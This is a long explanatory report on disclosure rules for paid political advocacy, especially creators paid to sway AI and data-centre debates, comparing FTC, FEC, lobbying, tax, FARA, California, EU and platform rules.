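In 2026 investors and officials who favour building data centres began to claim that China was behind the local opposition. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said, "It's not organic and local, some of this is foreign-sourced dark money." Gavin Baker, a fund manager, suggested on the technology podcast *All-In* that the Chinese Communist Party might be funding a campaign. Michigan Public reported that many of the people promoting the theory have money in AI.

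The most specific accusation came from Kevin O'Leary, an investor and television personality whose company was planning a data centre in Utah about twice the size of Manhattan. O'Leary said his staff had examined internet addresses and found "two cells" in the state working for the Chinese government. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a firm that helps Democratic candidates, along with several of their current and former employees.

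Both organisations denied it. Elevate had posted about the project but was not leading the opposition, and Gabi Finlayson, a senior partner, said nobody pays the firm to make content. According to the nonprofit's communications director, O'Leary claimed that millions of dollars had come from the Chinese Communist Party. The nonprofit's tax filings show revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. The filings predate the fight over the project, so they cannot rule out later payments, but nobody has produced evidence of any. O'Leary did not respond to several requests for comment.

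The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which mainly advocates for the crypto industry, published a report in May blaming Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and left-wing American groups. The report offered little direct evidence that they were working together, and several of the groups denied receiving Chinese money. Darren Linvill, who helps run the Clemson University centre that tracks foreign influence campaigns, said of independent researchers' results: "We haven't found much." Linvill added that Chinese state media seemed more interested in promoting China's own data centres. Linvill could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but thought China had no need to make them because real people were already angry.

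In the one genuine operation, a group of accounts, probably run by a private Chinese company for provincial governments, used ChatGPT to write posts and make images against data centres. The operators posed as Americans and stressed rising electricity prices. This was undisclosed paid advocacy, and OpenAI banned the accounts. OpenAI needs data centres, so it had an interest in making the operation sound important, but Ben Nimmo, who leads its investigations of such threats, said that the debate "existed already" and that there were no signs the operation had succeeded.

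The broader theory still reached Congress. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked the FBI's director and two of Trump's technology advisers whether the government had evidence of Chinese influence on the debate. One of the advisers was David Sacks, a regular host of *All-In*. The request was reasonable, since only the government may be able to trace some foreign payments. But it also drew official attention to a thinly supported claim, and lawmakers who believe the claim have an excuse to disregard constituents who oppose a project. The opposition in Utah had some effect anyway, as O'Leary agreed to shrink the data centre to a quarter of its planned size after the president of the state Senate raised concerns.

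### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI said it subpoenaed Encode and other nonprofits in 2025 to find out who funded them and whether those backers held stakes in rival companies. Politico, however, describes the subpoena to Encode's Nathan Calvin as being over his work on California's AI safety law. Asking who funds a campaign is a fair way to look for hidden advocacy, and a subpoena can reveal donors who don't appear in any public record. But if the questions are about lobbying, a group has to reveal its plans to a company on the other side of the bill, whether or not anyone hid the funding.

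The subpoenas would have helped OpenAI politically if they had exposed a rival's money or frightened the groups into silence. The public record contains no such exposure, and Encode did not go quiet. California passed its law, and in 2026 Calvin was still criticising OpenAI's lobbying, though he welcomed its support for audits in Illinois. But Encode has a lawyer on its staff. A smaller group might decide that opposing a company is not worth the legal bill, and outsiders would rarely learn that it had stopped.

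### The cost to honest speakers

People other than creators also face false accusations of being paid. A parent who worries about China, or a retired engineer who thinks state laws will slow useful research, may sound much like someone reading a sponsor's script.

Accusers usually face no penalty for being wrong, while the accused have to spend time replying. Alliance for a Better Utah mocked O'Leary's claim with a hammer and sickle in a fundraising video. It was also helping five residents sue over a lack of consultation about the data centre, and the facts that would decide that complaint were the same whoever funded the group.

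Openness about funding can also be a disadvantage. Because Anthropic announced its gifts, critics can call Public First a company's proxy whenever it supports a bill. They cannot base that charge on donors whose names they do not know, including most of Public First Action's own. A group considering publishing its donor list has to weigh the trust it may gain against giving its opponents donors to attack.

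## What United States law requires to be disclosed

Federal law generally lets a group like Public First Action keep its donors' names private. Several federal laws do require disclosure of who is paying, but Congress wrote each for a narrow purpose, such as protecting shoppers or informing voters about candidates, so a campaign about a bill can fall outside all of them.

In a hypothetical campaign, an American AI company gives $2 million to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which pays a marketing agency $500,000. The agency pays a creator $5,000 for an Instagram video urging followers to call their senators and oppose a bill that would require safety audits. The video mentions no product or candidate, and the creator does not reveal the payment. On these facts, nobody in the chain has broken a federal disclosure law, and nobody ever has to tell the followers that the company paid.

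### Endorsement rules cover products

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices. Its Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain when a paid recommendation is deceptive. A creator who takes money to recommend a product has to say so clearly, and the company and its agency can be liable too. If the AI company had paid for praise of its chatbot, the video would have needed a plain label.

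The guides apply only to advertising. The FTC explains in its guidance that a message is not an endorsement unless it is advertising by or for a marketer. Truth in Advertising, a consumer watchdog, adds that the agency can regulate only commercial speech. Some marketing agencies tell creators about this limit. Currant Social's *FEC Disclosure for Political & Advocacy Content* advises that individual creators can decide whether and how to disclose paid political partnerships, but that organisations should never pressure them to keep quiet.

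The line between promoting a product and promoting a political cause is not always clear. In 2023, according to the law firm Finnegan, the FTC sent warning letters to two trade associations, 12 dietitians and other online health influencers. The American Beverage Association had paid for posts endorsing the safety of aspartame, an artificial sweetener. A trade association has no brand of its own to sell, so the letters suggest that paid reassurance about a whole class of product can count as advertising. By that logic, a creator paid to tell parents that chatbots are safe would probably need a label, but could attack a chatbot safety bill without one, although both videos would help the same sponsor.

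### Election rules and the 2023 decision on creators

Federal election law requires political committees, such as super PACs, to put "paid for by" disclaimers on their public advertising, whatever the subject. Anyone else, including a nonprofit, needs them mainly when an advertisement expressly urges people to elect or defeat a candidate, or asks for political contributions. The hypothetical video comes from a nonprofit and concerns a bill, so these rules don't cover it.

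The Federal Election Commission's (FEC) advertising disclosure rules would probably not cover a paid online post, even if a super PAC had paid for it and it attacked a senator by name. When the FEC first applied its advertising rules to the internet in 2006, it chose not to make bloggers disclose payments from campaigns. It reasoned that the campaigns' own reports would show the payments, and it agreed with a commenter that requiring more of bloggers than of other paid people "would not be fair".

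The FEC reopened the subject in 2013. On December 14, 2023, all six commissioners approved a rule, in force since March 2024, that extends disclaimer requirements to messages "promoted for a fee" paid to a website, app or advertising platform. FEC's *Technological Modernization* (2024), which contains the rule and its reasoning, explains that a video asking for contributions needs a disclaimer if a political committee posts it and pays the platform to show it to more people, but not if the committee pays an individual to post it to that person's followers.

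The FEC reasoned that followers have sought out the creator, who decides what to share with them. *FEC Adopts New Rules for Internet Communications and Candidate Salaries* (2023), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, compares the creator to someone on a soapbox. Speaking there costs nothing, even if a campaign pays the speaker, much as it might pay an employee who posts about the campaign on a personal page. Wiley Rein, which had submitted a comment in the proceeding for the conservative group Citizens United, welcomed the result.

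Two Democratic commissioners, Ellen Weintraub and Shana Broussard, voted for the rule but objected to this part of it. They pointed out that a creator must disclose payment for endorsing toothpaste but not for endorsing a candidate (Weber, 2026, *How to Close the Federal Election Commission’s Dark Money Loophole*).

The disagreement is about what the sponsor is buying. Since 2006 the FEC has treated online political messages as advertising when someone pays for access to an established audience through a forum that another person controls. In 2025 Campaign Legal Center argued that creators sell exactly this kind of access. The FEC's soapbox comparison suits a supporter who takes a small fee for something they would have posted anyway, but it fits badly when a sponsor picks the creator from a database and supplies the wording.

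Campaign reports are also a poor substitute for a label. The Biden and Harris campaign reported paying nearly $4 million to Village Marketing Agency in the 2024 election, but neither the campaign's reports nor the agency's public list of work names the creators. The reports come out after people have watched the videos. In 2022 John Fetterman's Senate campaign paid the reality television star Nicole "Snooki" Polizzi for a video mocking his opponent for moving from New Jersey. The video went viral and carried no notice of the payment.

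### Lobbying law and the Harriss decision

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers people who are paid to contact members of Congress, their staff or senior executive officials. If the hypothetical company employs lobbyists against the audit bill, its quarterly reports must name the subject and give its total lobbying expenses. The reports need not mention the video, because the creator contacts no official and the followers who call their senators are unpaid. The act also excludes material distributed to the public from its definition of a lobbying contact, so no amount of grassroots spending requires registration by itself.

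A nonprofit that employs lobbyists must name any organisation that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and actively takes part in planning, supervising or controlling it. It does not have to name a company that gives general support and leaves the planning to the nonprofit.

The focus on direct contact goes back to *United States v. Harriss*, a 1954 Supreme Court case. A 1946 federal lobbying law was worded broadly enough to cover almost anyone who raised or spent money to influence legislation. The government charged Robert Harriss, a commodities broker, and others with failing to report such spending, and a trial judge struck the law down as too vague. The Supreme Court upheld it, five to three, by interpreting it to apply only to people who collected or received money, had influencing legislation as a main purpose, and intended to do so through direct communication with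 members of Congress.

In *Harriss*, the Court accepted the case for disclosure. It reasoned that legislators cannot study every pressure on them and that Congress only wanted to know "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much". Its idea of direct pressure even included an "artificially stimulated letter campaign", which resembles today's paid grassroots campaigns. The Court therefore left open whether Congress may require reports on grassroots lobbying, and Congress kept to direct contact when it replaced the law in 1995.

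Congress has chosen more than once not to require paid grassroots firms to register. In 2007, a Senate ethics bill would have required some of them to do so, but senators voted 55 to 43 to remove the provision. The American Civil Liberties Union and conservative Christian groups both opposed it, fearing that it would burden organisations that merely urged citizens to speak up.

### What a 501(c)(4) has to publish

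The nonprofit in the hypothetical campaign must file an annual tax return that anyone can read. The return lists the group's revenue, its officers, its larger grants and its five highest-paid contractors above $100,000. The agency would probably be listed, perhaps with a description such as "media services". The creator would not be listed, because the agency paid the creator.

The company would not appear either, because the public copy of the return can omit donors' names. Since 2020 these groups have not had to send the names to the tax authorities, although they must keep a record of them. Supporters of this privacy argue that people who give to unpopular causes risk harassment, but the same rule also protects a large company that risks only criticism.

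Even the information on the return comes late. A group that uses the calendar year files its 2026 return in May 2027, or by November with an extension. A payment to an agency in January 2026 could therefore go undisclosed for 22 months, long after the vote on the bill.

A nonprofit that pays for election advertising must report some donors, but generally only those who gave for that purpose. A donor can avoid being reported by giving without specifying a purpose.

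### Broadcast sponsorship

Viewers would learn more if the nonprofit bought television time for the same message. Federal law has long required radio and television stations to announce who paid for sponsored material. For messages on political or controversial issues, stations must also keep a public list of the sponsoring group's leading officers or directors.

If a company funds a nonprofit's broadcast advertisement, the sponsorship announcement would normally name the nonprofit, not the company. In *Loveday v. FCC* (1983), a federal appeals court held that stations could generally accept a committee's claim to be the sponsor and did not have to investigate who financed it. The committee in that case had campaigned against a California smoking measure with money from tobacco companies. A front group can therefore comply with the broadcast rules without disclosing who funds it.

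These rules do not apply to Instagram videos or streaming services. Political advertisements on streaming services might also lack election disclaimers. Campaign Legal Center's *Campaign Finance Regulations Must Address Influencers and Streaming Platforms to Protect Voters* describes two people watching the same programme and the same political advertisement, one on ABC and the other on Disney+. The ABC viewer would see a disclaimer, but the Disney+ viewer might not.

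### Foreign money and the Tenet Media case

The disclosure rules for the hypothetical campaign would be very different if the company were foreign. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), passed in 1938, covers people who do political or publicity work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, company or other "foreign principal". They must register with the Justice Department, report their payments and activities, and label the material they distribute. Agents of foreign private companies can often register under the lobbying law instead, which requires less.

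FARA can also apply to someone who acts for an organisation that a foreign principal finances in major part, so the nonprofit, the agency and the creator might all have to register. No federal law covers intermediaries in this way when domestic money is spent on persuading the public about a bill.

In September 2024 federal prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with conspiring to violate FARA and to launder money. According to the indictment, they sent nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company, which reporters identified as Tenet Media, and the company paid well-known conservative commentators for videos. It published almost 2,000 of them, which received more than 16 million views on YouTube. The stated source of the money was a fictitious wealthy European investor.

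The commentators said they had been deceived, and prosecutors did not charge them. KSL's *Congress pushes to require social media influencers to disclose some payments* (2026) quotes the allegation that the videos were "often consistent" with Russia's interest in amplifying American divisions. The charges did not require the videos to be false or to mention Russia. An American billionaire who hid behind the same invented investor would have misled the commentators' followers just as much, but would have had no duty to register as anyone's agent.

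The two defendants were believed to be in Russia, so a trial is unlikely. In February 2025 the Justice Department also told prosecutors to reserve criminal FARA charges for conduct resembling traditional espionage, which makes similar cases less likely. In August 2026 Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, and three colleagues from both parties proposed explicitly adding creators to the act. The bill's definition covers anyone with a monetised social media account, according to *Rep. Anna Paulina Luna Introduces Bipartisan Bill Requiring Influencers to Disclose Payments* (Office of Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, 2026). The act's definition of a publicity agent is already broad enough to cover many of these people, so the bill would mostly remove doubt about whether they are included, and it would not affect domestic sponsors.

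### Who enforces the rules

The FEC needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty. In early December 2026 it had two, Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, both Democrats. It lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, after two Republicans resigned and President Trump fired Weintraub, and a third Republican left five months later. Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* a backlog of more than 300 cases on December 7, with about a third nearing the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

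The FEC still processed and published campaign reports throughout the midterms, so journalists could track Leading the Future's money. But it could not investigate Campaign Legal Center's complaint about the super PACs' alleged shell companies. It also could not act on a June complaint from Barry Moore, an Alabama congressman running for the Senate, who alleged that a primary opponent had coordinated with eight paid or otherwise compensated social media accounts.

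A Senate committee approved two Republican nominees to the FEC, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on December 1 (Greenwood 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on December 7 and seemed likely to confirm them. The FEC would then have exactly four members, two from each party, so any one of them could block an investigation.

Even a full commission has often failed to act. According to Campaign Legal Center, its six members regularly split 3–3 along party lines for more than a decade. The group's *From Dysfunctional To Destructive* (2025) lists the 2023 online disclaimer rule among recent decisions that reduced disclosure. Campaign Legal Center often sues the FEC, so it is not a neutral source on the agency, but the rule's effect on creators is clear from its text.

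When the FEC does impose penalties for hidden payments, they tend to be small and late. In 2016 three nonprofits agreed to pay a total of $233,000 for not disclosing that another nonprofit had financed their advertisements in the 2010 elections. In 2022 Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and the Democratic National Committee agreed to pay a combined $113,000. They had paid for opposition research through a law firm and reported the money as legal costs.

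The FTC's letters about aspartame were only warnings, but other agencies have sometimes gone further. In 2020 Sinclair, a television company, agreed to pay the FCC $48 million to settle several investigations, including one into paid stories about a cancer institute that had aired during news programmes and elsewhere without proper disclosure. The lobbying law allows fines of up to $200,000 for each violation, but the government seldom seeks them, and its cases have mostly concerned missing paperwork. None of these agencies, however well staffed, could have penalised anyone in the hypothetical campaign.

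### The 2025 petition and the PAID Act

In October 2025, Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to reverse its decision on creators. Its *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) proposes that political messages "created or promoted for a fee" should count as public advertising, whoever receives the fee. It suggests that the FEC could exempt payments below a set amount to protect small creators. The commission had already lost its quorum when the petition arrived, so it has not been able to adopt or reject the proposal.

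Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced the *Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers (PAID) Act* on June 2, 2026, and Senator Adam Schiff, also of California, introduced a Senate version in July. The House bill would require a political committee that pays someone to post online to ensure that the post clearly names the committee as the payer (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Committee employees could post on their own accounts without a notice, unless posting there was their main job.

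The bill goes further than the existing rules by covering any content that a political committee pays for. It would therefore apply to a creator whom Leading the Future hired to attack a state AI law, even if the video named no candidate. The text makes no exception for super PACs funded by dark money, although NOTUS's *Influencers Embrace Push to Add Disclaimers on Paid Political Content* reported that it leaves them out. The label would name only the super PAC, not its donors.

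Takano concedes that the bill omits 501(c)(4) groups and hopes to cover them in an amended or separate bill. This is a large omission for the AI debate because Build American AI and Public First Action are both 501(c)(4)s. A sponsor with both a committee and a 501(c)(4) could hire creators through the nonprofit. English reports in *Your Favorite Internet Personalities May Be Bought And Paid For By Politicians* that Takano also acknowledged that campaigns could still obscure payments through vendors. The bill requires a committee to notify the person it pays about the label, but if that person is an agency, it does not expressly require the agency to tell the creator.

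The House bill went to the Committee on House Administration. The Senate version had not received a vote by August, according to AP's *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid*. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first.

The DISCLOSE Act of 2026 is a more ambitious bill. According to the office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, it would stop groups from using transfers to hide the original donor, make outside groups name their top funders in political advertisements, and require disclosure of payments to creators who promote or oppose a candidate. That last provision would still not cover the hypothetical creator, who mentioned only a bill. Earlier versions of the act have failed in Congress since 2010.

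### The case against regulating creators

Sean Cooksey, a Republican member of the FEC when it adopted the 2023 rule, called it "a win for free speech on the internet", according to Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers*. People who opposed a broader rule feared that it would discourage ordinary citizens from speaking about politics online. Someone paid $100 to make a few videos for a local candidate has no lawyer and might stop posting to avoid a federal complaint. Regulators would also have to decide which posts were paid, which could invite complaints from creators' opponents.

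Braeden Sorbo, a conservative creator with over 2 million TikTok followers, supports disclosure but told NOTUS that a spoken notice could ruin a short video. Sorbo prefers on-screen labels and thinks a system like X's community notes, in which users add context to posts, would work better than a government mandate. Takano replied that television advertisements are often as short as these videos and still carry disclaimers. Allie O'Brien, a progressive creator who favours a legal duty to disclose, doubted that Congress understands social media well enough to police it.

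Exempting payments below a minimum would address much of the concern about amateurs, and professional creators already have to label commercial work. The objection is stronger against wider proposals. Weber wants disclosure of any "material connection", including gifts, perks and special access. The Democratic convention gave credentials to more than 200 creators in 2024, and such a rule might have required many of them to label their later posts about the party. A rule that covered only cash would protect people who were merely invited to an event, but sponsors could easily get around it by offering perks instead.

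### The federal rules compared

The disclosure rules that require a notice to the audience mostly apply only to products, candidates or television, and most of the others require only filings.

| Regime | What triggers it | What it reveals | To whom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC endorsement rules | A paid recommendation of a product or service | The creator's tie to the seller | The audience | Messages about laws or candidates |
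| FEC disclaimers | Paid advertising by a political committee, or by others if it expressly backs or opposes a candidate or seeks contributions | The group that paid | The audience | Posts by paid creators; most nonprofit messages about bills |
| FEC reports | Money that a political committee raises or spends | Donors and direct suppliers | Anyone who searches the filings | Donors to a nonprofit that funds the committee; creators hired through agencies |
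| Lobbying Disclosure Act | Paid contact with federal officials, above set thresholds | Clients, subjects and total expenses | Anyone who searches the filings | Grassroots lobbying |
| Tax return of a 501(c)(4) | Annual filing | Revenue, officers, larger grants and top contractors | Anyone who asks for the return, often more than a year later | Donors and subcontractors |
| Broadcast sponsorship rules | Payment for material on radio or television | The named sponsor | The audience | The sponsor's funders; online video |
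| FARA | Political or publicity work for a foreign principal | The principal, payments and activities | The Justice Department's public register, and the audience through labels | Domestic money |

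## Stricter rules in states, in Europe and on platforms

In the hypothetical campaign against a safety audit bill, a company funds a nonprofit, which hires an agency, which pays a creator. The participants would have to disclose more in several US states, and much more in the European Union. California's rule for creators covers only elections and carried almost no penalties when it was tested in the 2026 governor's race. The EU's rule also covers messages about bills, and Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising there rather than comply.

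### California's rule on paid posts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 678* (2023) applies when a committee pays someone to post online for or against a candidate or ballot measure. The post must include a readable or audible notice that the committee paid the person, and the committee must tell the person about this duty. A group becomes a committee in California once it raises $2,000 in a year for election campaigns or spends $1,000 on them independently, so a nonprofit can be one.

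A regulation from the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the state's campaign watchdog, applies the rule to content that looks like the speaker's own opinion and appears on a page outside the campaign's control. Viewers are least likely to suspect a sponsor behind such posts. The notice has to name the committee but doesn't have to name its donors.

The rule does not cover posts about bills. The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, which OpenAI's lawyers set up, was a political committee backing a ballot measure. If it had paid a creator to praise the measure, the creator would have had to name the coalition, but not OpenAI. After the debate moved to the Legislature, a paid post praising a similar bill, SB 1119, would not have needed a disclosure.

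The 2023 law was also weak because it exempted creators from every penalty and allowed the FPPC only to ask a court to require a missing notice. A court order takes months, and by then most of a video's viewers have already seen it.

### The Steyer inquiry

Reporters found many breaches in the June 2026 primary. LAist's *Can you trust that post about Tom Steyer?* describes accounts linked to Jaz Roche, a creator who says elsewhere that she lives in Pennsylvania. They posted 34 times in ten days in support of Steyer or against his main Democratic rival, Xavier Becerra. On one account she was presented as a "so-cal girlypop", and she did not mention in her first video that the campaign was paying her. Another account belonged to a supposed Californian called Isabel Mendoza, who looked identical to an influencer based in Florida.

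The problem went beyond one campaign. The New York Times investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted found three paid posts for Katie Porter with no notice. Seven more had a notice that viewers could find only by opening the section where TikTok hides possibly offensive comments.

Two creators who supported Becerra, and who say nobody paid them, complained to the FPPC about Steyer's campaign. The two had posed as another campaign in emails to Steyer's creators to get them to talk about their work. The FPPC opened an inquiry into one video, for which the campaign had paid creator Isaiah Washington $10,000. Steyer's campaign replied that its contracts required disclosure and that it did not review posts in advance. It told Semafor that the creators were responsible for disclosing.

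The evidence is mixed on whether the campaign had told its creators about the rule. The complaint alleged that it had not, according to a *Los Angeles Times* article on the California State Senate's *In The News* page. An agency working for the campaign had advertised for creators, and it appears to have added the sentence about disclosure only when it amended the advertisement in May. But Shaka Smith, a creator with more than 700,000 followers, said the campaign had told him that a notice was compulsory. Smith opened one video with the words "This is an ad", according to Austin (2026) in *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters*.

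Steyer's campaign filed its own complaint, partly about Jay Gonzalez, who had made pro-Becerra videos before and after joining Becerra's staff. According to the Miami Herald, the complaint alleged that Gonzalez had added notices to some posts late. The rule exempts campaign employees who post on their own accounts unless such posting is their main job, so whether Gonzalez was exempt as an employee depended on what Becerra's campaign had hired him to do.

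The Steyer inquiry was still open in early August, according to Austin. Even if the FPPC found that creators had broken the rule, it could not fine them, because the law in force during the primary exempted them. The campaign itself faced legal risk mainly if it had failed to notify the creators, and it could cite its contracts as evidence that it had done so. The complaint, once public, led Roche and several other creators to add notices to their posts, but many viewers had already seen the posts by then.

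The FPPC would also have struggled with posts that nobody could link to a payment. Semafor found that a dozen Instagram accounts with millions of combined followers had shared the same clip against Becerra at the same time. It was unclear whether anyone had paid them. In Greenwood's *Q&A* (2026), FPPC chair Adam Silver discussed a practice, already common in entertainment, that tricks people into thinking a candidate has wide support. He did not know of an earlier case at the agency.

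### Penalties from 2027

Governor Newsom signed a stronger law in September 2026. If a creator leaves out the notice, the creator and the committee that paid for the post are jointly liable, so the state can collect the whole penalty from either (CalMatters, *AB 1130*, 2026). Campaign reports must also identify payments for such posts. *California will fine paid political posts $5,000* (Stan, 2026) reports that the law closes a gap left in 2023. The maximum penalty applies to each violation, so a campaign with hundreds of unlabelled videos could owe a great deal.

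Both chambers passed the bill without a vote against it. Nakano (2026), in *Legislative Update*, puts the first-year cost to the FPPC at $258,413, which pays for one enforcement position. One extra investigator cannot watch thousands of accounts, so the agency will still depend on complaints from rivals and reporters. Dustin Torreverde, a creator who takes no campaign money, supports openness but told Austin that small creators would struggle to pay for lawyers. Joint liability partly eases this concern because it gives the FPPC a reason to pursue the committee, which usually has more money and wrote the contract.

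Few other states have comparable rules. Austin counts only Texas, whose ethics commission adopted its rule in 2024, while The Philadelphia Inquirer counts four states including California. Bills have failed in Utah and Georgia. All these rules apply only to state and local races, so they do not cover a creator paid to support a candidate for Congress.

### State laws on grassroots lobbying

Some states do cover campaigns about bills, but they do so by requiring reports to the state. Washington State voters approved one of the earliest such laws in 1972. Anyone who spends more than a small sum urging the public to influence legislation must register as the sponsor of a grassroots campaign. The thresholds were originally $500 in a month or $1,000 in three months, and the state has since raised them for inflation. The sponsor must report which legislation it wants to influence, who contributed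 money, and which advertising or public relations agents it hired. In the hypothetical campaign, these reports would identify the nonprofit and the agency, and also the company if its gift counted as a contribution to the campaign.

California requires anyone who spends $5,000 or more in a quarter on influencing state legislation or regulations to file a report, and it counts money spent on urging other people to contact officials. New York also treats such appeals as lobbying once spending passes $5,000 in a year. It goes further than California by requiring a group to name each source that provided more than $2,500 for its lobbying, if the group spends more than $15,000 a year on lobbying in New York and that is at least 3% of its total spending. Charities are exempt, and a 501(c)(4) can ask for an exemption if disclosure would probably expose its donors to harassment. A nonprofit that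 spent heavily on opposing the RAISE Act could have had to name donors whom federal law let it keep secret.

Reporters and opposing lobbyists can use these laws to find out who is behind a campaign, but someone watching a creator's video still sees no notice. The laws also burden small groups. In a 2007 study for the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that opposes such rules, the economist Jeffrey Milyo asked 255 people to fill in states' campaign finance forms. On average they completed 41% of the tasks correctly. A company with compliance staff would find the same forms easy, so low spending thresholds burden amateurs most.

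California also has an outright ban on faking public opinion about bills. State law already barred lobbyists and lobbying firms from creating "a fictitious appearance of public favor or disfavor" towards a proposed law, or writing to officials in the names of invented people or of real people who had not agreed. AB 1736, which Newsom signed in July 2026, extends the ban to companies and groups that employ lobbyists, according to Nakano. From January 2027, such a company will no longer be able to blame its lobbying firm if the company itself sends forged letters.

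The ban would probably not have applied to the emails about gas appliances in southern California, because it covers state officials and the air-quality board is a regional body. It also targets invented support, so it may not cover the most common form of paid persuasion, in which a real creator who sincerely opposes a bill takes an undisclosed fee to make a video about it.

### The European Union's regulation

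Regulation (EU) 2024/900, on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, has applied in full since October 10, 2025. It covers political messages that someone normally pays for, or that an organisation produces itself as part of a campaign. A message from a party, candidate or other political actor counts as political unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from a company or charity counts if it is "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, how people vote, or a legislative or regulatory process, at any level from the EU to a town council.

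An advertisement must meet both parts of that test. A chatbot advertisement might make viewers friendlier to AI companies, but its purpose is to sell the chatbot. A paid video that asks followers to write to their representatives about an AI bill clearly meets both. Build American AI's early posts, which praised American AI and mentioned no law, would be a difficult case. An authority would have to weigh the sponsor, timing, audience and wording to decide whether the posts aimed to influence legislation.

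The regulation excludes opinions that people express in a personal capacity, such as a creator's unpaid views. It also excludes journalism, unless a third party pays for the particular piece. It covers a creator's paid post even if the creator believes what it says.

Each advertisement needs a label stating that it is political and naming the sponsor and any organisation that ultimately controls the sponsor. Where relevant, the label must identify the election or law at issue and disclose the use of targeting. It must also direct readers to a longer notice giving the amount spent, whether the money came from public or private sources and from inside or outside the EU, and who paid, if not the sponsor.

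Sponsors have to declare to agencies and publishers that an advertisement is political and give them accurate information. Companies that sell political advertising services must keep records for seven years. In the three months before a vote, they may not sell these services to sponsors from outside the EU, apart from permanent residents with a right to vote. Online advertisers can use personal data to target people only if those people gave them the data directly and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising.

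In the hypothetical campaign, the label would show European followers the nonprofit's name. The notice would also have to name the company if the company controlled the nonprofit or paid for the video. But it might not name a company that had made a general gift to a nonprofit that chose its own campaigns, which is how donors to a 501(c)(4) avoid being named in American election reports.

National authorities enforce the rules, and fines can reach 6% of a sponsor's or company's annual income or turnover. Some governments had not yet given their authorities all the necessary powers when the regulation took effect. The largest early consequence came from the companies that sell the advertising.

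### Why Meta and Google stopped selling political ads

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU before the regulation applied. It objected that the definition of political advertising could cover an extremely wide range of issues, and said it could not reliably identify such advertisements. Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable, and stopped carrying advertisements about elections and social issues in the EU that October.

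Their objection is partly reasonable. An advertisement about heat pumps may be commercial one month and political the next, when parliament takes up a heating bill, and a platform that misclassifies it could face a large fine. But both companies already ran systems for labelling political advertisers and archiving their advertisements, and the regulation did not forbid them to continue. They may have decided that a small line of business was not worth the legal risk.

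The withdrawal hurts groups that relied on cheap online advertising, including charities that campaign on health or the environment. Large companies can still buy newspaper space, hire lobbyists or pay creators. Direct payments to creators are the biggest gap, because neither platform handles them. The label rule still applies to these posts, but enforcing it depends on someone discovering the payment.

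Google and Meta, then called Facebook, said in 2018 that they would stop selling advertisements for state and local elections in Washington State, after the state tightened its rules on what sellers must disclose on request. Such advertisements continued to appear on Facebook, and in 2022 a judge fined Meta $24.7 million for 822 violations of the disclosure law. A seller's ban therefore may not end the advertising or the seller's legal duties.

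### The EU lobbying register

The EU also has a Transparency Register for organisations that try to influence its laws. The agreement behind it, last revised in 2021, covers communication campaigns and grassroots initiatives as well as meetings. Commissioners and their senior staff meet only registered lobbyists. Registered consultancies list their clients, and registered nonprofits have to name any contributor that provides more than €10,000 and more than 10% of their budget.

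The register relies mostly on what organisations declare about themselves, and its heaviest sanction is removal, under which an organisation loses its access for up to two years. It also does not reveal a hidden funder that provides less than 10% of a nonprofit's budget.

In October 2022 three Social Democratic members of the European Parliament complained to the register that large technology companies had lobbied on the EU's main digital laws through groups that appeared to represent small businesses and start-ups. They argued that lawmakers had met these groups without knowing whose interests they served. Small businesses can be sincere members of an industry-funded association, as they were in the tobacco industry's coalition, so the complaint depended on whether the groups had disclosed their funding.

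### Platform rules and how well they work

Platforms have their own rules, which apply even to messages about bills that US disclosure law does not cover. TikTok bans paid political advertising, including posts that creators are paid to make. Since 2020, Meta has let US campaigns pay creators if the posts carry its paid partnership label. YouTube asks creators to tick a box when a video includes paid promotion and then shows viewers a brief notice.

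TikTok's ban may discourage disclosure, since creators who honestly label a paid post risk having it removed. The ban protects users only if TikTok can find paid posts without the creator's help, which it usually cannot because the payments happen off the platform.

TikTok has done badly in tests of its checks on ordinary advertisements, which are easier to screen. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness and researchers at New York University submitted advertisements containing false claims about the US elections, and TikTok approved 90% of them. Global Witness repeated the test in 2024 with eight advertisements. TikTok approved four, and the group withdrew those before anyone could see them. The samples are tiny, but TikTok should have rejected every advertisement because they all broke its ban on political content.

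The best large study, *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022), examined 33.8 million Facebook advertisements from pages that had run political ones. Facebook required advertisers to declare political content and tried to catch those that did not. It missed 61% more undeclared political advertisements than it caught. In the United States, 55% of the advertisements it flagged were not political, so its checks also penalised honest advertisers. During Facebook's temporary ban on political advertising around the 2020 election, some advertisers continued to run undeclared political advertisements. That ban is the closest precedent for the EU bans, and it suggests that some advertisers will evade them too.

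Nobody has a comparable figure for paid political posts by creators, because researchers cannot see the payments. Figures for commercial posts offer a rough guide. *How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?*, by Ershov, He and Seiler, used a model trained on labelled posts to search more than 100 million Twitter posts and estimated that 96% of the sponsored ones had no disclosure. The share fell only slightly as enforcement became stricter. In 2024, the European Commission reported that 97% of the 576 influencers it checked posted commercial content, but only one in five consistently disclosed it.

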